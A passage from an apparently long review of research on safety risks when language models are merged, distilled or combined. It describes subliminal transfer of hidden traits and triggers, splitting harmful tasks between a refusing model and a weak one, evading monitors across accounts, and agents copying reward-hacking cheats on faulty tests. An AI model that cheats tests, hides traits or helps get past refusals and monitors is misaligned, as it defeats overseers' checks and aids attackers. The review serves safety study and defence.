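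The simplest repair, which needs no safety data, is to merge a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this reduces the loss of safety while improving performance on the task. In the toy example, averaging a parent that scores 0.7 with the base would bring its score back up to 0.85.

This works only if the earlier version was safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-tuned models with the raw model it came from, and their scores on a test of toxic language worsened to about the level of the raw models. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because the raw model is already public and the merged model must be at least as safe. That assumes a merged model's safety always falls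 between that of its parents, which is plausible for two such closely related models but not guaranteed.

### Screening the components

A developer who could recognise unsafe parent models from their weights would not need to run them. Ma and colleagues tried this by comparing a safety-trained model with a public copy that had its refusals removed. The difference between the two gives a direction in the weights that corresponds to losing refusals. They then measured what share of a candidate model's weight changes lay along that direction. The share was about 0.1% for models fine-tuned on maths, code, medicine, finance and law, and 99% for an uncensored model made by the same method as the public copy.

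The screen did much worse on models made in other ways. Ma and colleagues checked six public uncensored versions of Qwen, five of which answered many harmful requests (42–68%). Of these five, the one made by the reference method scored 99% on the screen, two scored about 30%, and the other two scored 0.1% and 0.2%, much like an ordinary maths model. A model fine-tuned on harmless general instructions also scored low, at 3.4%, although merging it raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 20% to 28%.

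When the screen finds something suspicious, the developer can subtract that part of the changes and merge the rest. For the uncensored model made by the reference method, this cut Qwen's rate from 46% to 18% and Llama's from 31% to 18%, while maths accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. For one of the models that scored about 30%, the rate fell only from 62% to 42%. For one that the screen had missed, it barely changed, from 47% to 45%.

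Zhang and colleagues apply a similar approach to image generators. Their method disturbs the input in several standard ways, looks for parts of each parent that react in suspicious ways, and shrinks those parts towards a trusted base. The hidden faults never appeared in three runs of all 14 cases. Image quality was less consistent. The portraits averaged 164 on a standard measure where lower is better, but one case scored 340. The method needs a base that the developer trusts and a small set of clean images.

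If a developer can run a candidate parent language model, sending it harmful requests is a more sensitive check than inspecting its weights, as Ma and colleagues concede. Their 400 requests exposed all five of the effective uncensored models, including the two that the weight screen had scored like a maths model.

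## Experiments on training one model on another's output

Someone who merges models has the parent models' weight files and can test or inspect them. In distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, the reuser may have only those answers. The student can copy much of the teacher's visible behaviour, and experiments since 2025 show that it can also pick up traits that no reader would find in the answers.

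### How distillation works

The reuser prompts the teacher on the subjects the student should learn, then fine-tunes the student on the good answers, such as code that passes its tests.

Answers are enough because a language model does only one thing. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Suppose that after "Take this tablet with", the teacher gives 70% to "food", 20% to "water" and 10% to "milk". A reuser who holds the teacher's weights can read off these probabilities and train the student to match them by reducing

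D = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is the teacher's probability for a fragment, q is the student's, and the sum covers all possible fragments. D is zero only when the two models agree.

A customer with API access usually sees only the word the teacher outputs. But if the teacher gives "food" a probability of 70% and "water" 20%, about 700 of a thousand answers will have "food" and 200 will have "water". Training on many such answers pushes the student towards the same probabilities, though less efficiently than training on the probabilities directly. The customer does not need to know how the teacher computed them.

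### How much of a capability passes over

A student can only copy what the prompts bring out of the teacher, and it may be too small to learn all of that. The student also has abilities of its own, which makes the teacher's contribution hard to measure. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled a larger model into a smaller one in each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using a public set of instructions with reference answers. The students' scores for following instructions rose from 20–22 to 29–30, but fine-tuning on the reference answers without a teacher raised them just as much. The score measures overlap with a reference text, which is a crude test of ability, so it may have missed a contribution from the teacher.

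Models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare material first. If a teacher gives an unusual but correct answer 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of not including it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and the student then has no example to learn from. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how, over several rounds, common patterns come to dominate and performance on rare cases deteriorates early. Keeping enough human-written data in each round reduces the damage.

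### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described the hidden kind of transfer in a preprint in July 2025 and in Nature in April 2026, and called it subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a teacher model, in its standing instructions, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
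4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining replies and ask for its favourite animal. The student is a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes student models trained on numbers from a model that had been instructed to prefer owls. The students named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, against 12% for controls trained in the same way on numbers from a model without that instruction. Training on numbers therefore does not by itself explain the preference.

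The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the teacher was misaligned. Students of misaligned teachers gave violent advice of the kind quoted in Live Science's headline. The researchers caution that the traits they tested were simple, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

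### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student started from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. This statement of the theorem follows *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

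A model with two weights shows why. The base's weights are (10, 20), and the teacher's, after it acquires its trait, are (14, 19), a difference of (4, −1). Suppose that on some prompt about numbers, raising the first weight by 1 raises the output by 2, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 1. The teacher's output is then 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 higher than the base's. Training a student that starts from the base to close this gap moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, for instance by (1.4, 0.7). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the student's overall distance from the teacher still falls from 4.1 to 3.1.

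Suppose the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. If d is the difference between the teacher's weights and the base's, and J lists the effect of each weight on the output, the student's training step is proportional to (J · d)J. The step's component towards the teacher is proportional to (J · d)², which cannot be negative but is zero if the trait does not affect that output. If the student starts from other weights, the gap between the two models' outputs also reflects their different starting points, so this component can be negative.

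The theorem covers a single small training step, so it does not predict how far thousands of steps will take the student or whether its behaviour will visibly change. Still, the early experiments fit the theorem's condition. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

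*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher and student start from the same weights, and both have some extra outputs that play no part in recognising digits. The teacher trains on labelled digits. The student then trains on random noise to reproduce only the teacher's extra outputs. The student learns to recognise digits without training on any digits or labels.

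### Replications and failures

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the number experiment on Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models with 4 to 8 billion weights in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (September 2026). They trained each student on 10,000 replies. They could not repeat the main tests on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for it.

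The effect was clear in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It also varied with what the teacher favoured. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, against 0.06% for the control. But students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Replacing the numbers with chess moves generally weakened the effect, and using shorter numbers strengthened it.

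Small changes to the set-up can remove the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, using adapters of different ranks. At rank 32, the student named the wolf in 50% of answers, up from 9% before training. This fell to 13% when the researchers questioned the student without the system prompt used in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"). The effect was weaker at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

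Some work concludes that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of adapters. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that it doesn't require adapters. The difference may be because that paper used base models rather than chat models. Even so, a company that trains all of a model's weights instead of an adapter cannot assume that it is safe from subliminal learning.

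A failed replication doesn't prove that a model is immune to subliminal learning. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's trait from data that had no visible effect on the student. When they changed how they trained the student, for example by adding meaningless text to its instructions, the effect appeared in models that had shown no sign of it.

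### How numbers can carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the model's internal signals. An instruction to love cats shifts these signals in a fairly constant direction. The shift makes the model favour cats in conversations about animals, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks when continuing a list of numbers, because of quirks specific to that model. A student model with the same quirks can fit those numbers better by acquiring the shift, and it then acquires the preference for cats as well.

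They tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. Removing the shift from the teacher, while leaving its instruction in place, nearly eliminated the effect on students. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed over half of the acquired preference. The explanation also predicts which traits transfer. When adding the shift directly to a model didn't make it favour an animal, training a student on that animal's numbers didn't either.

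A teacher model may not even be necessary. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers, but skipped those they calculated would make the model favour a chosen animal less. This changed which animals the models named as their favourites. The numbers that worked best varied between models, so they seem to reflect accidental associations in each model rather than a code that all models share.

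### Skills and conditional behaviour

A one-line instruction can give a model a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complex behaviour passes from teacher to student when both share a base model.

In one experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary task that no model could have seen before. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions, and the researchers removed all digits and words related to the task from its responses. After training on the teacher's probabilities for this text, a student could explain 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained only on the text learned to answer in the right format but could not predict the network's outputs.

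Training on text alone improved a skill that the student already had. A student that counted letters correctly 27% of the time reached 44% after training on unrelated answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters, and 60% with a different adapter. A control student stayed at 27%.

Another teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained only on number sequences and the teacher's probabilities for them, but answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on those with a man's. In a chess game that a model could win only by cheating, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat 58% of the time, compared with 11% for the untrained model. All the students showed these behaviours less often than their teachers, but a test that did not include the trigger could easily miss a conditional behaviour such as answering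 in French.

### Transfer between different models

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the number lists with 52,000 general instructions, such as requests to explain a term or write a message of sympathy. They told the teacher to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to keep its answers short. They removed answers that matched any of about a hundred patterns related to the target, then had another model look for any remaining favourable sentiment.

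The hidden preference passed to models from other companies. GPT-4.1 students trained on Gemma's answers named Reagan as their favourite in 80% of tests and the United Kingdom in 50%, even after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. Controls trained on short answers without the preference stayed near zero. The strength of the transfer was unpredictable. With Reagan as the target, Qwen3-14B reached 96% and Gemma-4-12B only 6%.

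Filtering hardly helped. A judge model that was told the target and exactly how the researchers had made the data flagged at most 6% of it. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced the GPT-4.1 student's rate for Reagan to 60%.

The shared starting weights in the theorem are therefore sufficient for some movement towards the teacher, but hidden transfer does not require them. Number lists seem to transfer traits mainly through one model's quirks. Broad text may also transfer them through faint associations of wording that all models have learned from human writing. For example, one answer in the pro-British data listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. The judge caught that hint, but thousands of weaker ones might together have an effect. Draganov and colleagues suggest such an explanation but have not proved it. It fits their finding that open-ended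 prompts, which leave the teacher more choice of words, transferred the preference much better than narrower ones.

Even the narrower form may not need a shared starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between raw models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was much weaker between different chat models than within the same one. Using a different base model probably reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

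### Detecting and blocking hidden traits

Inspecting the data is a weak defence. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers written by teachers with a preference from ordinary numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) finds that a preference can pass between models through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, even sentences that contradict it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) looked for signs of the trait in the parent model's internal signals as it processed the data, and found none.

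Hu and colleagues had more success by working backwards from the data to the teacher's instruction. Their program searches for the instruction that best predicts the data, which should be the one the teacher had, and has the model put it into words. On numbers from Qwen teachers instructed to love a particular animal, it named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The search uses the model the teacher came from, so someone who distils a hosted model could not apply it in this form.

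Egan and colleagues look for hidden traits in the student model by fine-tuning copies of one base model on several different datasets from the same teacher. The weight changes that help with a task vary from task to task, while a hidden trait should appear in all the copies to a similar degree. Their method finds the direction of weight change that is most consistent across the copies, and exaggerating it makes the model mention the trait unprompted. So far the method has recovered animal preferences. It always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether that direction represents a trait. It can also fail if the copies pick up the trait to different degrees or if the trait is useful for the tasks.

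A developer who knows which trait to look for can prevent some of the transfer. Liu and colleagues penalised the student for moving too far in the direction of a known trait, which cut malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss of performance on the main task. But Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes acquire a trait that is only similar to the teacher's. A defence aimed at the exact trait may therefore be too narrow.

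A simpler check is to question the student model after training. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, direct questions about favourite things raised suspicion in every evaluation of a model with a preference for Reagan that needed no trigger, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Whether safeguards survive

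Most distillation uses only harmless prompts, so the student gets no refusals to imitate and has to rely on whatever refusals it had before.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can survive training on another model's output. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on about 1,000 harmless answers from a teacher of the same model. The Llama student then answered 2 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1 for its teacher, and the Qwen student answered 6, compared with 4 for its teacher.

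The researchers also weakened the teachers' refusals by altering their internal signals, and again collected only answers to harmless prompts, so a reuser who read the training data would have seen no harmful requests. When the Llama teacher answered 45% of harmful requests, its student answered only 5%, but when the teacher answered 97%, the student answered 33%. Qwen was more susceptible. Its student answered 12% when the teacher answered 23%, and 60% when the teacher answered 92%.

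A student model can become less safe even when its teacher still refuses harmful requests. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiment, all three students became more willing to answer harmful requests, although the training examples were harmless. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered on two tests.

| Student | Test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
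| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12 | 23 | 40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 27 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 12 | 13 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16 | 53 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 18 | 32 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36 | 42 | 41 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on the same examples without a teacher did as much damage as fine-tuning with one, so the loss is probably the familiar side effect of fine-tuning. The Llama student's result on HarmBench is the clearest case where the teacher seems to have made things worse.

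These students trained in the chat format, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. Leaving out the markers during training mostly preserved the refusals but made the students somewhat less useful. The large increases came when teacher and student used the same format. When only the student used the chat format, the rates for Llama and Gemma rose by no more than about two percentage points. The combination therefore seems to matter more than either format alone, although Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format.

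*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained a Llama model on the answers of Meditron-7B, a medical model. The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the Llama model before training. It had picked up the teacher's fluency in medicine but become less cautious. Because the teacher itself answered most of the prompts unsafely, this doesn't show what would happen with a safer teacher.

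Developers can also use distillation to put safeguards into a model. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher so strongly towards refusal that it also declined nearly all harmless instructions, but its students learned the safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) sets out a way to repair a model that has lost its refusals. The student learns from the original safe model on harmful prompts and from the damaged model on ordinary tasks, so that it keeps the damaged model's new skills. Both methods deliberately train on refusals, which someone distilling only for coding or medical knowledge would not do.

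### One company training on another's outputs

When a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model, as several firms have been accused of doing, the effect is mostly ordinary imitation. The company's model can learn the other model's skills, style and mistakes, whichever base model it started from. The company can read the answers before training and remove what it doesn't want.

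Hidden transfer is a smaller concern when a company trains its model on a competitor's output. The competitor's weights are secret, so the company has to start from a different base model, and it usually gets text rather than probabilities. Transfer through number lists and transfer of arbitrary skills worked best without these limits. The main reason to take the risk seriously is Draganov and colleagues' finding that broad text can carry preferences between models, since a company copying general abilities would collect that kind of text. However, they explicitly instructed their teacher models to favour something, and an ordinary commercial model's leanings might leave a weaker trace. Someone who wanted to spread a preference could also publish a dataset made for that purpose.

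The risk is probably greater among companies that build on the same open-weight model. Suppose the hospital in Tallinn uses Heron-Med to write practice cases, and another firm fine-tunes its own copy of Heron on them. The teacher and student models then started from the same weights, possibly without either organisation knowing. The hub has no field for recording a model's teacher, so if the hospital later finds a fault in Heron-Med, the firm will know to retest its own model only if it kept a record of where its training data came from.

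## Experiments on models used together on one task

A person can combine several models without changing them by giving each one part of a task. Unlike merging or distillation, this produces no new model to test, and each company sees only the requests sent to its own model. Some researchers have tested what one person can do with such a combination. Others have studied groups of AI agents that share work or resources.

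### A hard harmless part and an easy harmful part

Many harmful tasks contain a difficult part that is harmless by itself and an easy part that is plainly harmful. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, point out that an adversary can split such a task between two models. A capable model that refuses harmful requests will still do the difficult part, and a weak model with few refusals will do the easy part. This can happen even if each developer tested its own model properly, because the capable model never produces anything harmful and the weak one could not have done the task alone.

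Formally, the person can use a set of models, M. At each step, the person looks at everything the models have produced so far, picks a model from M and sends it a prompt. A test, r, scores the output 1 if it is the harmful output the person wanted and 0 otherwise. The person succeeds as soon as an output scores 1, and fails after N steps without one. If M contains only one model, this is the usual test of whether someone can misuse that model.

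The person must also be limited in some way, since someone who could write the harmful output alone could have any model copy it out. Jones and colleagues therefore consider people who want to automate the work, and future models that can do things no human can.

The main experiment paired each of 100 programming exercises with three security flaws that a careful programmer would avoid, making 300 cases. The aim in each case was to produce a working program that contained the chosen flaw, like one an attacker might try to slip into a public software project. The capable model did the programming, and the weak model was responsible for the flaw. GPT-4 then judged whether the program worked and whether it contained the flaw. The table gives the percentage of cases in which both were true.

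| Weak model | Alone, in one step | Alone, with the task split | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Sonnet | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 | 3 | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 17 | 42 | 40 | 50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25 | 16 | 24 | 30 | 31 |

Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded in none of the cases because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B alone never exceeded about 3%, but the two models together succeeded in 43% of cases. Llama did hardly better when it handled both parts of the task itself, so splitting the task does not explain the difference. Since Llama evidently would put flaws into Claude's programs, it probably failed alone because it lacked programming skill.

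The gain was much smaller for Mixtral, which succeeded in 25% of cases alone and 31% with Opus. Combining Mixtral with Haiku, the least capable Claude model, brought no improvement. A second model can only help by adding abilities that the weak model lacks, so the jump from 3% to 43% is the most favourable case and not a typical one.

Jones and colleagues conclude that the risk will grow as both kinds of model improve, but their data support this only loosely. Opus was the best partner for four of the five weak models, but with the three strongest of these its lead over Haiku was 4 to 8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The size of the weak model also did not reliably predict performance, since Llama 2 7B did better than Llama 2 13B. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) provides some later support, finding that larger models from the same family can give more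 harmful results when the task is split in the same way.

Claude 3 Opus wrote the exercises and the flaws, and nobody tried the programs on a real system. Having security experts judge all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, so GPT-4 judged them. It was not one of the models being tested, but if it tended to mistake polished code for working code, it would have favoured programs that Claude had written. A smaller experiment, which combined two image generators to make nude pictures, avoided this problem because the researchers judged the results themselves, without knowing which method had produced which picture. For pictures of people in unrealistic settings, the combination succeeded 30% of the time, and neither generator alone succeeded more than 2% of the time.

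### Tests with newer models

To measure how much a capable model helps an attacker, researchers have to subtract what the weak model can do without it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define this gain, usually called uplift, as

uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone.

A test can reveal uplift only if its questions are too hard for weak models and capable models refuse them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions, and only 50 on biology passed all their filters. GPT-5 answered 1% of these correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a small open-weight model split up the questions and combined the answers, the success rate was 45% to 51%.

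These figures overstate the uplift, because the questions are multiple-choice and the weak model alone did about as well as guessing. If they have four options, like the older test they came from, guessing scores 25%, so GPT-5 probably added 20 to 26 percentage points.

Several direct jailbreaks of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose refusals were weaker than GPT-5's, worked better than splitting the questions, but the best jailbreak of GPT-5 reached only 19%. Attackers therefore have more reason to combine models as companies improve their models' refusals.

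Researchers at Microsoft tested a more flexible arrangement with models from 2026. In Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, an open-weight model with its refusals removed runs on the attacker's computer and does most of the work. It consults a capable hosted model when it gets stuck, without revealing the aim. The researchers chose hacking tasks that met three conditions:

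- The capable model could solve the task.
- The capable model refused the task under a strict safety instruction.
- The local model failed it in three attempts, using the same supporting software but without anyone to consult.

In the next setup, the local model could consult the capable one, which still had the safety instruction. On one set of hacking puzzles, Gemma-4-31B solved 8 of 14 such tasks with help from GPT-5.5 and 7 of 9 with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The smaller Gemma-4-12B solved only 2 of 21 with GPT-5.5 and 4 of 15 with Claude. On a harder test involving flaws in real software, Gemma-4-31B solved 3 of 9 with GPT-5.5 and 2 of 3 with Claude. Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model of similar size, solved none of its 22 tasks with GPT-5.5 and none of its 13 with Claude. The local model evidently has to be good enough to ask useful questions and apply the answers.

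Some of these successes may be due to luck, because the local model got three more attempts at each task after failing the first three. The capable models had also solved all these tasks under their companies' ordinary safeguards and refused only when the researchers added a stricter instruction, so a real attacker could have asked them directly. The experiment shows that a model's refusal doesn't always prevent someone from getting the same capability another way, but it doesn't measure how well the companies' actual safeguards work.

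GPT-5.5 blocked a set of dangerous biology requests when asked directly. An AI judge scored the quality of the answers out of 100. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62 alone, 75 with the supporting software and 83 when it could also consult GPT-5.5. The software therefore added more to the score than GPT-5.5 did. Consulting GPT-5.5 helped most where the knowledge has many legitimate uses and least where a question was likely to reveal its purpose. Russinovich and colleagues caution that higher-scoring answers may not make anyone more capable in a laboratory.

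### Judging a release by the risk it adds

The usual way to decide whether a model is safe to release is to ask what it adds to what people can already get. Bengio and colleagues defined this added or marginal risk in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 as the risk of releasing a model openly compared with that of existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. If R(M) is the risk from all the models already available, the added risk of a new model m is

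R(M and m) − R(M).

Developers can easily underestimate the risk that releasing a new model adds if they test it only on its own. In the code experiment, Llama 2 70B had a success rate of 3% alone, Claude 3 Opus 0%, and the two together 43%. If the success rate is treated as the risk, whichever model is released second adds most of it. Llama adds 43 percentage points if it is released after Opus. Opus adds 40 if it is released after Llama, even though it never wrote a flawed program on its own.

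The result also depends on which other models are available. Llama with Claude 3 Sonnet already reaches 39%, so Opus adds only about 3 points if Sonnet is counted as part of the baseline. Each company in turn can reasonably say that its release changes little. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small additions can add up to a dangerous total, and they want an absolute limit on risk as well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects in particular to using existing open-weight models as the baseline. Since nobody can recall those models, each one raises the baseline for every later release.

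The opposite mistake is to ignore the baseline and block a useful model even though attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Tse and colleagues think comparing against the baseline is worthwhile but find that most evaluations still don't include this comparison systematically. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, its tools or how it is released.

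OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other models before publishing it in August 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

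Comparing models one by one in this way leaves out what they can do together. In the Microsoft tests, the larger Gemma model was much better than the smaller one at using help. A new open-weight model could therefore add risk by being good at directing other models, even if it contains no new dangerous knowledge.

Testing every combination is impractical, since 100 models form 4,950 pairs and even more groups of three. But a developer could learn a good deal from testing a few pairs. The maker of a hosted model could test it with the best uncensored models, and the maker of an open-weight model could remove its refusals and test it with the best hosted ones. Jones and colleagues add that developers should repeat these tests for as long as a model is in use, because a new model from another developer can make an older one more dangerous.

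### Monitoring sequences of requests

Even if each request looks harmless, a company may recognise a harmful task by looking at many requests together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this on simulated users. Their monitor keeps the most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and has a language model judge them as a group. They measured how often a detector ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, monitoring whole histories raised this from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker could still cause many false alarms by mixing in harmless requests, and the method assumes each attacker uses one account.

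*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption. Its monitor groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. To test the monitor, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b direct several copies of GPT-5.2, none of which was shown the full task. Together, the models solved 37% to 40% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, while gpt-oss-120b alone solved none. The researchers then hid the attacks in ordinary traffic.

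| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Monitoring across accounts helps, but attacks become harder to find as harmless traffic grows. With 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a refusal rate of 1.5% would disrupt about 400 harmless ones. Real services probably have a far larger share of harmless traffic, so a company would have to accept many more false alarms or catch fewer attacks.

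Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They tested ten policies against attackers whose accounts nobody could link, and allowed each policy to refuse only 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or refused too much. A monitor could stop the attack if it could group all the requests for one task, but it can't do so reliably when the accounts can't be linked. The two results are compatible, since the monitor in the table refused at least 1.5% of harmless conversations. Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that companies need something besides better classification, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts or some control over how people use the answers.

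Better grouping of requests may still help where attackers leave some pattern. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* describes a small model trained to group requests by their hidden aim instead of their wording. It did this better than much larger general-purpose models.

An attacker can also spread requests over several companies. Russinovich and colleagues note that a company can link requests made through its own service but generally cannot see what happens elsewhere. Companies could share warning signs, such as descriptions of suspicious requests or details of the accounts behind them, but none of these experiments tested that. Sharing could help against someone who uses several hosted models, although companies would have to reveal something about their customers to competitors. It would help less in the case Jones and colleagues describe, because the attacker does the harmful part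 with an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company sees the requests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models that work together can also cause trouble when nobody intends harm. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. The agents had to solve programming problems with automatic tests, one of which was wrong and failed every correct solution. Their instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

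Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the surrounding text. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Agents therefore seem to cheat partly because they take the acceptance as permission, and partly because the code shows them how to pass a test that honest solutions fail. If so, a company that rejects a cheat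 but leaves it in the shared record will only partly prevent copying.

Some agents cheated without an example to follow. With no teammate's work in view, one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings in the team chat, that share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, even though those networks also had a planted cheater. How far cheating spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

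Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record had no label.

Vaid tested six frontier models but did not mix them in the networks. All the agents in the first 14 experiments, including the large networks, were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid then tested other models separately by showing them an accepted cheat. Seeing one such cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The results therefore don't show whether cheating would spread between different companies' models in a live network, though Claude's behaviour suggests that some models might stop it.

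### One agent for each user

Agents can also interfere with each other because they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone (a coordinator) with a team in which each user had a separate agent. It used up to five models and 77 scenarios in which users with different goals shared a computing budget, a queue for code changes, a clinic's calendar or a group booking. There was not enough for everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

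| Shared resource | What the score measures | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for code changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

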